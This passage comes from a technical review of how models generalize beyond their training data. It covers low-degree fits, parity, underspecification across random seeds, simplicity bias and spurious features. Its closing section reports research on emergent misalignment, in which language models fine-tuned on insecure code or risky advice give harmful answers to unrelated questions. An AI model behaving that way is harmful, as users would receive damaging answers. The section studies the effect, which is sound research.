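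The theorem is about random parameters, not trained ones. If training drew at random from the parameter settings that fit the data, it would never produce a function that occupies zero volume in parameter space. Yoshida and colleagues cite experiments in which stochastic gradient descent behaved much like such a draw. Kövér and colleagues found that a preference for low sensitivity persisted after training, but do not claim that training is the same as a random draw.

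### Norms and curvature

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connect low degree with the size of the parameters and the sharpness of the solution, which they measure by the sum of the second derivatives of the loss. They hand-build a small Transformer that computes a given function of binary variables. If the function has ω terms, all of degree k, the sharpness of this network is at most of order ωk³, and the bound on its squared parameters also grows with k and ω. Assuming that training finds a solution that is no sharper and has no larger parameters than this network, they derive a bound on the error for new inputs.

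The assumption held in their experiments. On functions of degree 1 to 5 with up to 20 terms, the trained networks had roughly a hundredth of the sharpness and norm of the hand-built ones. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, as the bound predicts. But the trained networks often worked quite differently from the construction, so its sharpness and norm are an uncertain guide to theirs. The bound is also loose. Even for one favourable class of functions, it needs about two billion examples to become informative, or 8,192 if a measured estimate replaces one of its terms.

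The bound assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee in the unseen region. It can still suggest which fit a learner that avoids sharpness would favour. On the missing pair, the bound gives 2³ = 8 for the product and 1 each for x₁ and x₂. On the tied triple, it gives 24 for the three products and 3 for the three single variables. In both cases, the Transformer learned the fit with the lower value. On the ring, the product x₀x₁x₂ has a value of 27, and so does its substitute of three pairs and three single variables (3 · 8 + 3 · 1 = 27), so the bound does not explain the Transformer's clear preference there. These comparisons are rough, because the theorem requires terms of equal degree with positive coefficients and gives only an upper bound on sharpness.

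### Predicted and measured leakage

Several of the simplicity criteria predict an exact leakage on the binary tasks. For the missing pair, a fit with leakage α has the coefficient 1 − α on x₁ and on x₂, −(1 − α) on the constant and α on the product. Its average sensitivity is

2(1 − α)² + 2α²,

and this is smallest at α = ½. The sum of squared coefficients is 3(1 − α)² + α², which is smallest at α = ¾. The same calculation for the other tasks gives the following predictions.

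| Task | Degree profile | Average sensitivity | Sum of squares | Bidirectional Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied triple | 0 | ⅓ | ½ | close to 0 |
| Missing pair | 0 | ½ | ¾ | close to 0 |
| Ring | 0 | ¾ | ⅞ | close to 0 |
| x₀x₁ with x₀ frozen | 0 | ⅓ | ½ | close to 0 |

Only the degree profile agrees with the measurements in all four rows. Minimising average sensitivity would leave most of x₀x₁x₂ in place on the ring, so a general preference for low sensitivity is too weak to explain what Abbe and colleagues found. The causal network's leakages of 0.55 and 0.47 happen to lie near the ½ that the sum of squares predicts, but the leakages for the other placements of the same task do not.

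The degree profile fails on the AND of 20 bits, and low degree of any kind fails on the integer product. Program length does well on both. RASP-L has a built-in operation for the minimum, so a rule that outputs the smaller of two numbers should be short. But the same rule also fits the binary missing pair. On the unseen inputs there, both this rule and copying the nearest seen input give −1, which corresponds to a leakage of ½, whereas the Transformer of Abbe and colleagues output about −3.

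Neither program length nor nearness to seen examples predicts both results, unless x₁ + x₂ − 1 has an even shorter program on binary inputs. The difference may come from the third value, or from the longer training and higher learning rate in the integer experiment. Training the binary network for as long and at the same learning rate would separate these possibilities.

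## When the simplest fit is not the target, and what changes the choice

A preference for simple fits helps only if the simplest fit is the target. This is the case when the training data exclude every other function that is at least as simple as the target by the learner's criterion. The target fits the data, so a learner that returns the simplest fit must then return the target. The simpler the target, the fewer functions the data have to exclude.

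A random features model on many binary variables comes close to meeting these conditions when the target is the constant 1 and x₁ is frozen at 1. The model nearly minimises the degree profile, and 1 is the only constant that fits. If the target is x₁ instead, the training data are the same, but the constant 1 is now a simpler function that also fits, so the model is wrong whenever x₁ = −1. If the target is 1 and the other variables are real numbers, 1 is still the only constant that fits, but a model with the activation (1 + z)² no longer minimises the degree and leaves a weight of about 2/5 on x₁.

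The target also has to be simple by the criterion that the learner minimises. Simplicity depends on the language of description, so almost any target is simple by some criterion. For example, the AND of 20 bits has a one-line program, but a learner that minimises the degree profile gets it wrong if five of the bits never change in training.

### Parity by degree

The parity of k bits is the product x₁x₂…x_k, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Its degree is k, the highest possible. Suppose training covers every input with at most r entries equal to −1, where r is less than k. As shown earlier, exactly one fit of degree at most r exists. Abbe and colleagues write it out for parity. Let s be the number of −1s in an input. By the binomial theorem,

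(−1)ˢ = (1 − 2)ˢ = 1 − 2s + 4·C(s, 2) − 8·C(s, 3) + …,

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of s. Since s is a sum of single variables and a constant, C(s, i) has degree at most i. Stopping after the term with C(s, r) therefore gives a function of degree r. For s up to r the omitted terms are all zero, so this function equals parity on the training data. For larger s they are not.

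With four bits and r = 2, the fit is 1 − 2s + 4·C(s, 2). It is correct for zero, one and two −1s, where it gives 1, −1 and 1. For three −1s it gives 1 − 6 + 12 = 7 instead of −1, and for four it gives 1 − 8 + 24 = 17 instead of 1. The table shows the results for other values of r.

| Most −1s in any training input | Fit at two −1s | Fit at three −1s | Fit at four −1s | Average squared error, all 16 inputs |
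|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −5 | −7 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 17 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −15 | 16 |
| 4 (no gap) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the inputs with two −1s to the training data more than doubles the error. Even when only one input is missing, the fit is off by 16 on that input. For k bits, this error is 2ᵏ, so a fit to all but one of the 32,768 inputs of 15 bits misses the last output by 32,768. A model that matched the training data and output 0 everywhere else would do far better, with an average squared error of about 0.3 for four bits and r = 2.

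Keeping only the sign of the output doesn't make the fit correct on the longer inputs, where s is above r. The sign is the same for all of them, positive if r is even and negative if r is odd, so it is right only when s and r are both even or both odd.

Abbe and colleagues also prove a general lower bound. As noted earlier, the fit has a constant term of C(k − 1, r) up to sign, and parity has none, so the average squared error must be larger than

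C(k − 1, r)².

For four bits and r = 2, the bound is 9, well below the true error of 32, because it leaves out the differences in all the other coefficients. The theorem has the right formula, but the last line of the proof prints r + 1 in place of r. For six bits and r = 1, the average squared error is 32, which is above C(5, 1)² = 25 but far below C(5, 2)² = 100, so the formula with r + 1 cannot be a lower bound.

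The lowest-degree fit is not parity until the training data include inputs of every length. A learner that minimises degree therefore cannot extrapolate parity to longer inputs, however many shorter ones it is trained on. Abbe and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why networks fail on longer inputs, though their perceptron moved only part of the way to the low-degree fit.

When longer inputs are available, the low-degree fits can be useful as intermediate steps toward the target. Abbe and colleagues trained a perceptron on the parity of 30 bits in stages, first on the examples with at most one −1, then on those with at most two, and so on, moving to the next stage when the loss fell below 0.001. The network learned the target this way, but not when it was trained on all the examples at once, even with 100,000 of them. Both procedures end with the same examples, so the order adds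 no information about the target and only helps gradient descent find a function that the data already support.

### How long the training inputs must be

Parity is very simple under other criteria. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies functions that take a binary string of any length and return yes or no. The training set contains every string up to some length, each labeled with the correct answer. The learner, called the *minimum-complexity interpolator*, returns the least complex program that fits all the training data. Complexity can be program length or almost any other computable measure, as long as only finitely many programs fall below each level.

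Suppose the target has complexity at most c. Let N be the shortest length such that any two different functions of complexity at most c disagree on some string no longer than N. Chen, Ma and Li prove that training on all strings up to length N is enough for the interpolator to return the target. Every rival that is no more complex than the target disagrees with it on some training string, so none of them fits the data. They also prove that no learner can guarantee this with shorter strings. Some two functions of complexity at most c would then produce the same training set, and a learner that returns one of them is wrong when the target is the other.

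For some classes of functions, N has a simple bound. A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of its c states it is in. For automata, strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so strings of at most two bits suffice. These seven strings, counting the empty one, determine the automaton. A one-state automaton gives every string the same answer, so it can't fit them. With two states, the empty string and the string 1 must end in different states because their answers differ. The strings 0 and 1 show that a 0 leaves the first state unchanged and a 1 switches to the second. The strings 10 and 11 determine the two transitions from the second state in the same way.

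Minimizing the number of states therefore identifies parity at all lengths from seven short strings, while the other criterion needs full-length strings. This doesn't make the number of states a better criterion in general. A different target could agree with parity on strings of up to two bits and reject all longer ones. The seven answers would be the same, so the interpolator would still return parity, which would be wrong for that target.

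Chen, Ma and Li also give bounds for C-RASP, a language of counting programs related to Transformers. The simplest programs they consider accept a string if a·(number of ones) is greater than b·(length) + d, where a, b and d are whole numbers.

| Functions | Measure of complexity | Length of training strings that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| One-layer counting programs | largest parameter, T | of order T² |
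| Two-layer counting programs | largest parameter T, and K counts in the first layer | T to a power of order K |
| Context-free grammars | size of the grammar, c | no computable bound |

A *context-free grammar* is a list of rewriting rules, such as those that generate correctly nested brackets. For each grammar some finite length suffices, but no program can calculate a sufficient length from the grammar's size. If one could, a program could also decide whether two grammars generate the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and it has been proved that no procedure can decide this. Chen, Ma and Li show that, in general, a computable bound exists exactly when some procedure can decide whether two descriptions define the same function.

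Using any of these bounds requires an upper limit on the target's complexity, which the training data do not supply. Without that limit, the interpolator still reaches the target eventually, but it may be impossible to tell when. Suppose the target answers no to every string. However long the strings in the training data, the data also fit a function that answers yes to a single longer string. Even if the target is known to answer yes to only finitely many strings, no learner can wait until it is certain, give one final answer, and always be right.

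The procedure is also impractical in general. The obvious method is to test programs in order of complexity, but there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Finding the smallest finite automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. If complexity is the length of the shortest program in an unrestricted language, no algorithm can compute it. The training set also grows quickly. For an automaton with 10 states, it includes the 524,287 strings of length up to 18. Chen, Ma and Li chose the interpolator to set aside the dynamics of gradient descent, so their theorems don't establish what length of training strings a Transformer would need.

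### From fewer active variables to more

In the theorems about strings, longer inputs keep arriving until the data rule out every fit except the target. This never happens when a variable is frozen. In the paper that proposed encoding larger alphabets in binary, Chen, Yang and colleagues study training data in which only the first N₀ of N variables vary and the others stay at 1. They prove that no learner can extend every target from the active variables to the rest without prior knowledge.

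For any unseen input, exactly half of the yes-or-no functions that agree with the training data give yes. Either answer is therefore wrong for half of these functions, so every fit makes the same total number of errors over all of them, whether it is simple or complicated. Chen, Yang and colleagues state this for any finite set of outputs and any loss, but the result requires a loss that treats all outputs alike. For example, if the outputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, always answering 0 does better on average than always answering 1.

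The theorem gives every possible target equal weight. Someone with reason to expect certain targets can do better than this average, and choosing a model is one way to act on that expectation. The minimum-profile fit, for example, drops every frozen variable, so it is correct only for targets that ignore all of them.

Sums of three-digit numbers contain no information about how to add a fourth digit, unless one knows that every column works the same way. To study how a model could express this knowledge, Chen, Yang and colleagues simplify attention until its weights depend only on positions. If the model has a separate parameter for each position and training starts close to zero, the weights between positions that training never uses stay at zero. If all pairs of positions the same distance apart share one parameter, what the model learns about early positions carries over to later ones.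 It then succeeds exactly when every distance that the target uses also occurs in training.

They trained ordinary Transformers on sums of four-digit numbers, written without padding, and tested them on five-digit ones. A Transformer that used only relative positions failed, because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. A version that could measure positions from markers such as the plus sign was almost perfect after 200,000 training steps. Both versions are built on the assumption that one rule applies at every position, which would produce confident errors if the target's rule changed after the fourth digit.

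### Examples that break the constraint

Some changes to training alter which fit the model learns without adding information about the target. For instance, a higher learning rate leaves more weight on high-degree terms whether or not the target contains them. Labeling some inputs from the unseen region is the most direct way to add information.

A few such examples can make the fit worse if the learner still prefers low degree. Let the target be x₁x₂, with x₁ = 1 throughout training. The minimum-profile fit is x₂, which has an average squared error of 2 over the four combinations of values. Now add the combination x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1. Only the pair (−1, −1) is missing, but the minimum-profile fit becomes x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the average squared error rises to 4. The new example is correct, but it introduces a new constraint, that x₁ is −1 only when x₂ is 1. A learner that considers only single products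 of variables could have used the same example to rule out x₂, leaving x₁x₂.

The number of added examples also matters. If a fraction p of the training examples have x₁ = −1, the function x₂ is off by 2 on each of them, so its average squared error is 4p. Abbe and colleagues trained their networks until the loss was below 0.01. A network that computed x₂ could reach that threshold if the added examples made up less than one in 400 of the training examples.

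Still, Chen, Yang and colleagues stress that training on a few long examples is very different from training on none. In earlier experiments, including a tiny fraction of long sequences in training could greatly improve performance on long inputs. They think these sequences rule out the overly simple fits. A model trained only on three-digit sums can ignore every later digit, but if training includes a few five-digit sums, ignoring those digits increases its training error. This remedy needs someone who can label the new inputs correctly, which may be impossible if the constraint comes from the limits of what anyone can observe.

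### A penalty for asymmetry

We may also know that the target has a symmetry, and we can test a model for it without labels. Abbe and colleagues used such a test in training on the ring of 15 variables. At each step, they drew 256 random inputs from the full space, randomly reordered the variables, and added the average squared difference between the outputs before and after reordering to the loss. The Transformer's error fell from 8.14 ± 0.9 to 0.95 ± 0.13, and the model recovered most of the missing product x₀x₁x₂.

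It is surprising that this worked, since the target is unchanged by moves round the ring but not by most other reorderings. A calculation from the Walsh coefficients gives the size of the penalty. For each degree it is twice

(sum of squared coefficients) − (sum of coefficients)² / (number of products of that degree).

Neither the target nor the minimum-profile fit is symmetric, but the penalty is lower for the target, at about 29.0 compared with 37.8. The fit has a larger penalty because it replaces a single product with three pairs and three single variables, which are also unevenly spread over the ring. Among mixtures of the two functions, the penalty is smallest when about 85% of the product remains. No fit can reduce the penalty to zero, so training has to balance it against the training error.

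If the target had been the minimum-profile fit, the training data would have been identical, but the penalty would have increased the network's error. The network fits that target closely without the penalty, whereas any function with an error of 0.95 on the original target has an error of at least 3.4 on the minimum-profile one.

In other cases, the target has a symmetry that does not help select it. Reordering the bits changes neither the parity of all the bits nor its low-degree substitute, because both depend only on the number of −1s, so the symmetry penalty is zero for both. For majority with the missing pair, symmetry under reordering determines only one of the two unseen results. The votes (−1, −1, 1) are a reordering of (1, −1, −1), which occurs in training, so they must have the same result. The unanimous vote (−1, −1, −1) has no other ordering, so its result remains undetermined.

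### Attention masks

A *mask* changes which positions in a Transformer can exchange information. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights. Before that conversion, the mask adds a number to every score, and a strongly negative number almost entirely blocks the pair. *Making Transformers Logical* starts from a mask pattern designed by hand for each task and keeps the mask trainable. With a mask of strength c, a blocked pair begins with e⁻ᶜ times the weight of a permitted pair that has the same score. At the usual strength of 20, this factor is about two billionths.

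For comparison, the paper uses two methods that build the same pattern into the network's own starting weights. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task | Measure on unseen inputs | Ordinary start | Pattern in the starting weights (two methods) | Pattern in a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pair, target x₁x₂ | accuracy | 0% | 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Majority with missing pair | accuracy | 60% | 64%, 70% | 100% |
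| Ring | accuracy | 4% | 59%, 0% | 99% |
| Tied triple | squared error | 15.0 | 14.3, 15.1 | 5.4 |

The first three results are striking, but the masked network fails on the tied triple, where its error is slightly higher than the 4.8 that comes from answering 0 on every unseen input. The baselines also matter when interpreting these results. The minimum-profile fit for majority already has the right sign on half of the unseen inputs. On the missing pair, the ordinary network had an average squared error of 1.41 over all inputs, where the minimum-profile fit would have 4. Its output on the unseen pair was therefore about −1.4 instead of −3, so the mask corrected a network whose bias toward low degree was already fairly weak.

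The special starting weights failed even though they reproduced the patterns accurately. On the missing pair, the patterns from the starting weights and from the mask began equally close to the intended one. After ten passes through the data, the networks with special starting weights had moved far from it. Their attention had diverged from its initial pattern by about 2.8, compared with 0.00 for the mask, where 0 means no change. At the end of training, the values were about 2.7 and 0.05. The target and its rivals all have zero training error, so the loss does not preserve a pattern that matters only on unseen inputs. The mask lasts longer because small changes in a strong mask hardly affect the attention weights.

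A weak mask does not work on the missing pair. Accuracy on that pair was still 0% with mask strengths of 1 and 5, and with a strength of 10 it averaged 59% but varied widely between runs. The additional parameters do not help by themselves either. Masks initialized randomly or at zero also scored 0%, while a mask fixed to a correct pattern throughout training scored 80%.

The improvement comes from what the designer knows. For the missing pair, the mask lets only the first two variables interact. The AND of these variables equals x₁x₂ on all the training data but differs from it on the unseen pair. Someone who knew only that the first two variables interact would draw the same mask for both targets. With the same data and mask, the network would, going by these results, get AND wrong on the unseen pair every time. For majority, the design deliberately blocks the interactions that the low-degree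 substitute would need, so the designer must already know which fit is wrong. The paper acknowledges that this is in effect an oracle assumption, natural in logic and arithmetic but less so in language.

The same knowledge can also replace examples when the data have no structural gap. In the paper, Transformers trained on 4,000 of the million possible sums of two three-digit numbers were tested on the rest. A mask that linked matching digits raised the share of completely correct answers from 1% to 60%. For multiplication, with 30,000 examples, the share rose from 7% to 78%.

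### The shape of an average effect

People often don't know the full pattern of interactions but have some idea of how one variable affects the output. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, turn such knowledge into a penalty. The *partial dependence* of a model on a variable is its average output when that variable has a given value and the other variables keep their values from the data. The penalty measures how far this average is from a curve of a prescribed shape, and training can estimate the curve's parameters.

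Claes and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete from its age and seven other properties. They trained models only on samples up to 15 days old and tested them on older ones, assuming that strength grows with the logarithm of age. Applying the penalty only at ages that occurred in training brought little or no benefit, but applying it at evenly spaced ages over the whole range brought the error close to that of models trained on samples of all ages. The same happened when they predicted the acidity of lakes and rivers after training only on low-alkalinity data, and there the penalty restricted to the training range produced the worst models of all.

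The same happens in the exact examples. If x₁ is frozen at 1, all fits have the same partial dependence at x₁ = 1, so a penalty applied only there cannot separate them, but one applied at x₁ = −1 can. Requiring the average effect of x₁ to be flat singles out the constant 1 among the mixtures a + (1 − a)x₁.

Claes and colleagues also tried curves of the wrong shape. The method tolerated moderate errors, and even a vague curve greatly reduced the loss of accuracy outside the training range. But an average can hide a dependence completely. If x₂ is 1 and −1 equally often, the functions x₂ and x₁x₂ both average to zero at either value of x₁. The average effect of x₁ is flat for both functions, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

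## The same ambiguity in ordinary datasets and language models

In the exact examples, whoever built the training set chose the constraint and could list every unseen input. Nobody has such a list for photographs, medical records or text. People usually notice a gap in the training data only when models that did equally well on ordinary test data disagree about a new kind of input.

### Underspecification

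D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification* in their paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They define a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Unlike interpolators, these models need not fit the training data exactly.

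One of their examples contains a frozen variable, although they don't describe it that way. In a standard model of an epidemic, let x be the share of the population that is still susceptible, β the transmission rate and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. The number of infected people then grows at the rate

βx − 1/D.

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so x stays close to 1 and the infection counts determine only the difference β − 1/D. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and with β = 0.6 and D = 2. The two forecasts diverge once x falls, and at the peak about 15% of the population is infected in the first case and 1.5% in the second. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the peaks differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of D determined which forecast gradient descent produced.

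Genetic data contain approximate tied pairs because many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a risk score can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives from each cluster of such variants. The scores performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group. A score's rank in the first group was only weakly related to its rank in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135).

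For their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet images, on the same images with strong artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

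| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread was about 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet the accuracies were close together, but two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet. A larger network with much more pretraining reached 86.2% on ordinary images, and its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

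The seed explains only the differences between the 50 copies. All of them did badly on pixelated images, and most of that loss was shared. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that every well-trained model would be expected to share, such as a skin classifier's reliance on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. But a shared failure can also come from underspecification if the learner has a strong implicit bias. On the missing-pair task, Transformers with different random starts came close to the same low-degree fit, which was wrong on the unseen pair. So agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the data determine the function.

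Recent work has confirmed that seeds matter and examined the consequences for testing. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that claiming one medical imaging model beats another takes more evidence once seed variation is included as a source of uncertainty. Picking the best seed is not a reliable remedy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but for networks trained on a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation between results on the two sets was as low as 31%.

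### Training models to disagree

Training with different seeds reveals only the fits that ordinary training happens to reach. To find others, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together on the same labels and penalise any two that respond to the same small changes in an input. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two models' outputs with respect to the input, so it is zero if the gradients are perpendicular.

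Models could satisfy this penalty by relying on different isolated pixels, but we would learn nothing useful about the data from such models. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient close to the directions in which real images vary. Teney and colleagues estimate these directions from unlabelled images.

One test of the method used collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture alone was enough to determine the label. At test time, only one of the four still matched the label. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when the digit matched and about 50%, no better than chance, in the other three cases. With both penalties and some further training, the best of eight models scored 99.7% for the digit, 90.9% for the house number, 81.4% for the clothing and 67.4% for the vehicle. Networks trained directly on each test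 condition did about as well.

So the method can show that several rules fit a dataset, and it finds rules that ordinary training misses, but it can't determine which picture the label is supposed to describe. The scores above are for the best model in each condition, and identifying that model required labels from that condition.

The same limit appeared on medical data. Teney and colleagues trained 12 models to recognise tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from new hospitals. The best model reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, but accuracy at the original hospitals did not indicate which model would do best. The best model for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. However, a small amount of outside information was enough to choose a model, because accuracy on a labelled 1% of the new images (fewer than 1,000) correlated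 almost perfectly with accuracy on the full set.

The method also depends on the unlabelled images, which for the collages included the test images, where the four pictures varied independently. If x₁ is fixed at 1 in the unlabelled data too, the second penalty treats any response to x₁ as unrealistic and discourages every fit that uses x₁. The method would then fail to reveal the ambiguity.

### Reliance on the simplest feature

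The ordinary network's reliance on the digit in these collages is an example of a tendency that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) documented in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. One piece is enough if positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

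Shah and colleagues used synthetic inputs with 50 features, one simple and 49 with five bands, and each feature alone determined the label. When they shuffled the simple feature's values among the examples, a trained network's accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference.

Networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the rest. In one version, it carried no information in 10% of the examples, so a classifier that used it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while the banded features still allowed 100%. The preference for simplicity therefore lowered accuracy on ordinary test data, in addition to deciding among equally good fits. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed the problem.

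Shah and colleagues built these datasets so that one feature was clearly the simplest, and they only conjecture that the results hold more widely. In natural images, it is not obvious what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial data for this reason, and rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

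If a model relies on a feature that the target doesn't need, removing the feature seems an obvious improvement. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that it can make the model worse. In their smallest example, the target is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂,

and the model also receives a third input, s = z₁ + αz₂, which adds nothing to what z₁ and z₂ already contain. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

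Without s, the minimum-norm solution is 2z₁. With s, a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s fits as well, and its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. This second model computes

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model with s has coefficient α on z₂, the model without s has 0, and the target has 2. Removing s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. At z₂ = 1, removing it raises the squared error from 1 to 4 if α = 1, but lowers it from 9 to 4 if α = −1. The training example is the same for every α, so we can't tell from it whether removing s will help.

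Removal can also help some groups of people and harm others. Suppose the target is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and training again covers only z₁. The model with s computes 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which is correct for a group whose members differ only in z₁ and z₂. For a group whose members differ in z₃, its coefficient on z₃ is off by 4, compared with 2 for the model without s.

In these calculations s always follows its formula. If s can change independently of that formula, a model that uses it has a spurious dependence. Khani and Liang found both effects in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict whether a person wore lipstick and the spurious feature was whether they wore earrings. Removing that feature lowered average accuracy, but the model that kept it became much less accurate when the feature changed.

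The networks in Shah's experiments concentrated on one feature, whereas the minimum-norm solution divides its weight among several. Neither is safer in general, because the risk depends on how each feature relates to the target on inputs missing from the training data.

### Runs that learn different rules

On small artificial languages, researchers can say exactly which rule a network has learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 Transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. The accepted strings were all properly nested, and the rejected ones all had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers. The rules disagree on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers but are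 not properly nested, and training included no such strings.

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test strings. On strings where the rules give different answers, most networks fell into one of two clusters, counting or nesting. A small third group used only the first symbol. That rule doesn't fit the training data, and these networks didn't use it on ordinary strings. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on their settings and the random seed. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, moved one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting. If smaller weights mean a simpler rule, then which rule is simpler depends on the network's depth.

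Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could usually predict which rule a network would follow without testing it on an unseen string. In some networks, attention to a parenthesis depended on whether the nesting had failed at that point, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule. This pattern did not always cause the network to follow the rule, and some of the attention components that showed it worked against the nesting rule.

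Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. In every training question, the first auxiliary was also the main one, so the data fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary and a rule that moves the main one. The two rules produce different questions from a statement like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the main auxiliary comes second. None of the 50 models trained on questions alone, each with a different random seed, learned to move the main auxiliary.

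Qin and colleagues then added statements that the network only had to copy. When these contained clauses in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, the networks strongly favoured the main auxiliary. The copied statements fit both rules for questions, yet they changed which rule the networks learned. When 10% of the copied statements had a simpler structure, the outcome again depended on the seed. Runs that stabilised scored near 0% or near 100% on the new questions, and others kept switching during training.

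Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found two clusters of runs in arithmetic too. They trained Transformers from hundreds of random seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many network sizes, some runs handled the longer sums well and others failed, with few in between. Larger networks succeeded more often.

They also gave Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, a new random final layer and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. At one mixture, the retrained copies of the smaller version again formed two clusters, while those of the larger version recovered the skill every time. This is weaker evidence that the data are ambiguous, because the smaller models in the lower cluster had not learned to produce a valid answer at all. They had failed to learn the task rather than learned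 a different rule for it.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller, usually narrower set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one field, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The examples fit both a narrow rule, to answer badly in this field, and a general rule, to answer badly everywhere, because they include no questions from other fields.

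Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and looked for a run whose training loss was similar to or lower than another's but which behaved clearly better on other questions. They found none, and the largest such difference was small once they evaluated enough answers. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more broad misalignment.

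This is evidence that the broad solution is easy to reach and hard to avoid by adjusting the schedule. It does not show which solution is simpler, and a narrow one may exist that these schedules did not find. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning models on even the highest-voted chemistry answers written by people caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the most downvoted ones. This suggests that learning a harmful rule is only part of the explanation. Any further training may also undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

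In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches a model to a generally harmful character. They ran 822 test prompts through the original models and measured how far each prompt's internal activations were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data got the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because each data point averages up to 20 prompts and comes from the best layer, but the pattern held in many layers.

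Changing only the format of the examples, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

A linear layer behaves similarly, because training only adds multiples of its training inputs to the weights. If fine-tuning changes only a model's last layer, training on an input with internal features u changes the output for another input, with features v, in proportion to the inner product u·v. The new behaviour then spreads beyond the training field, though not to every input, and it spreads most to inputs with similar features. Real fine-tuning also changes the features, so this is at best part of the explanation.

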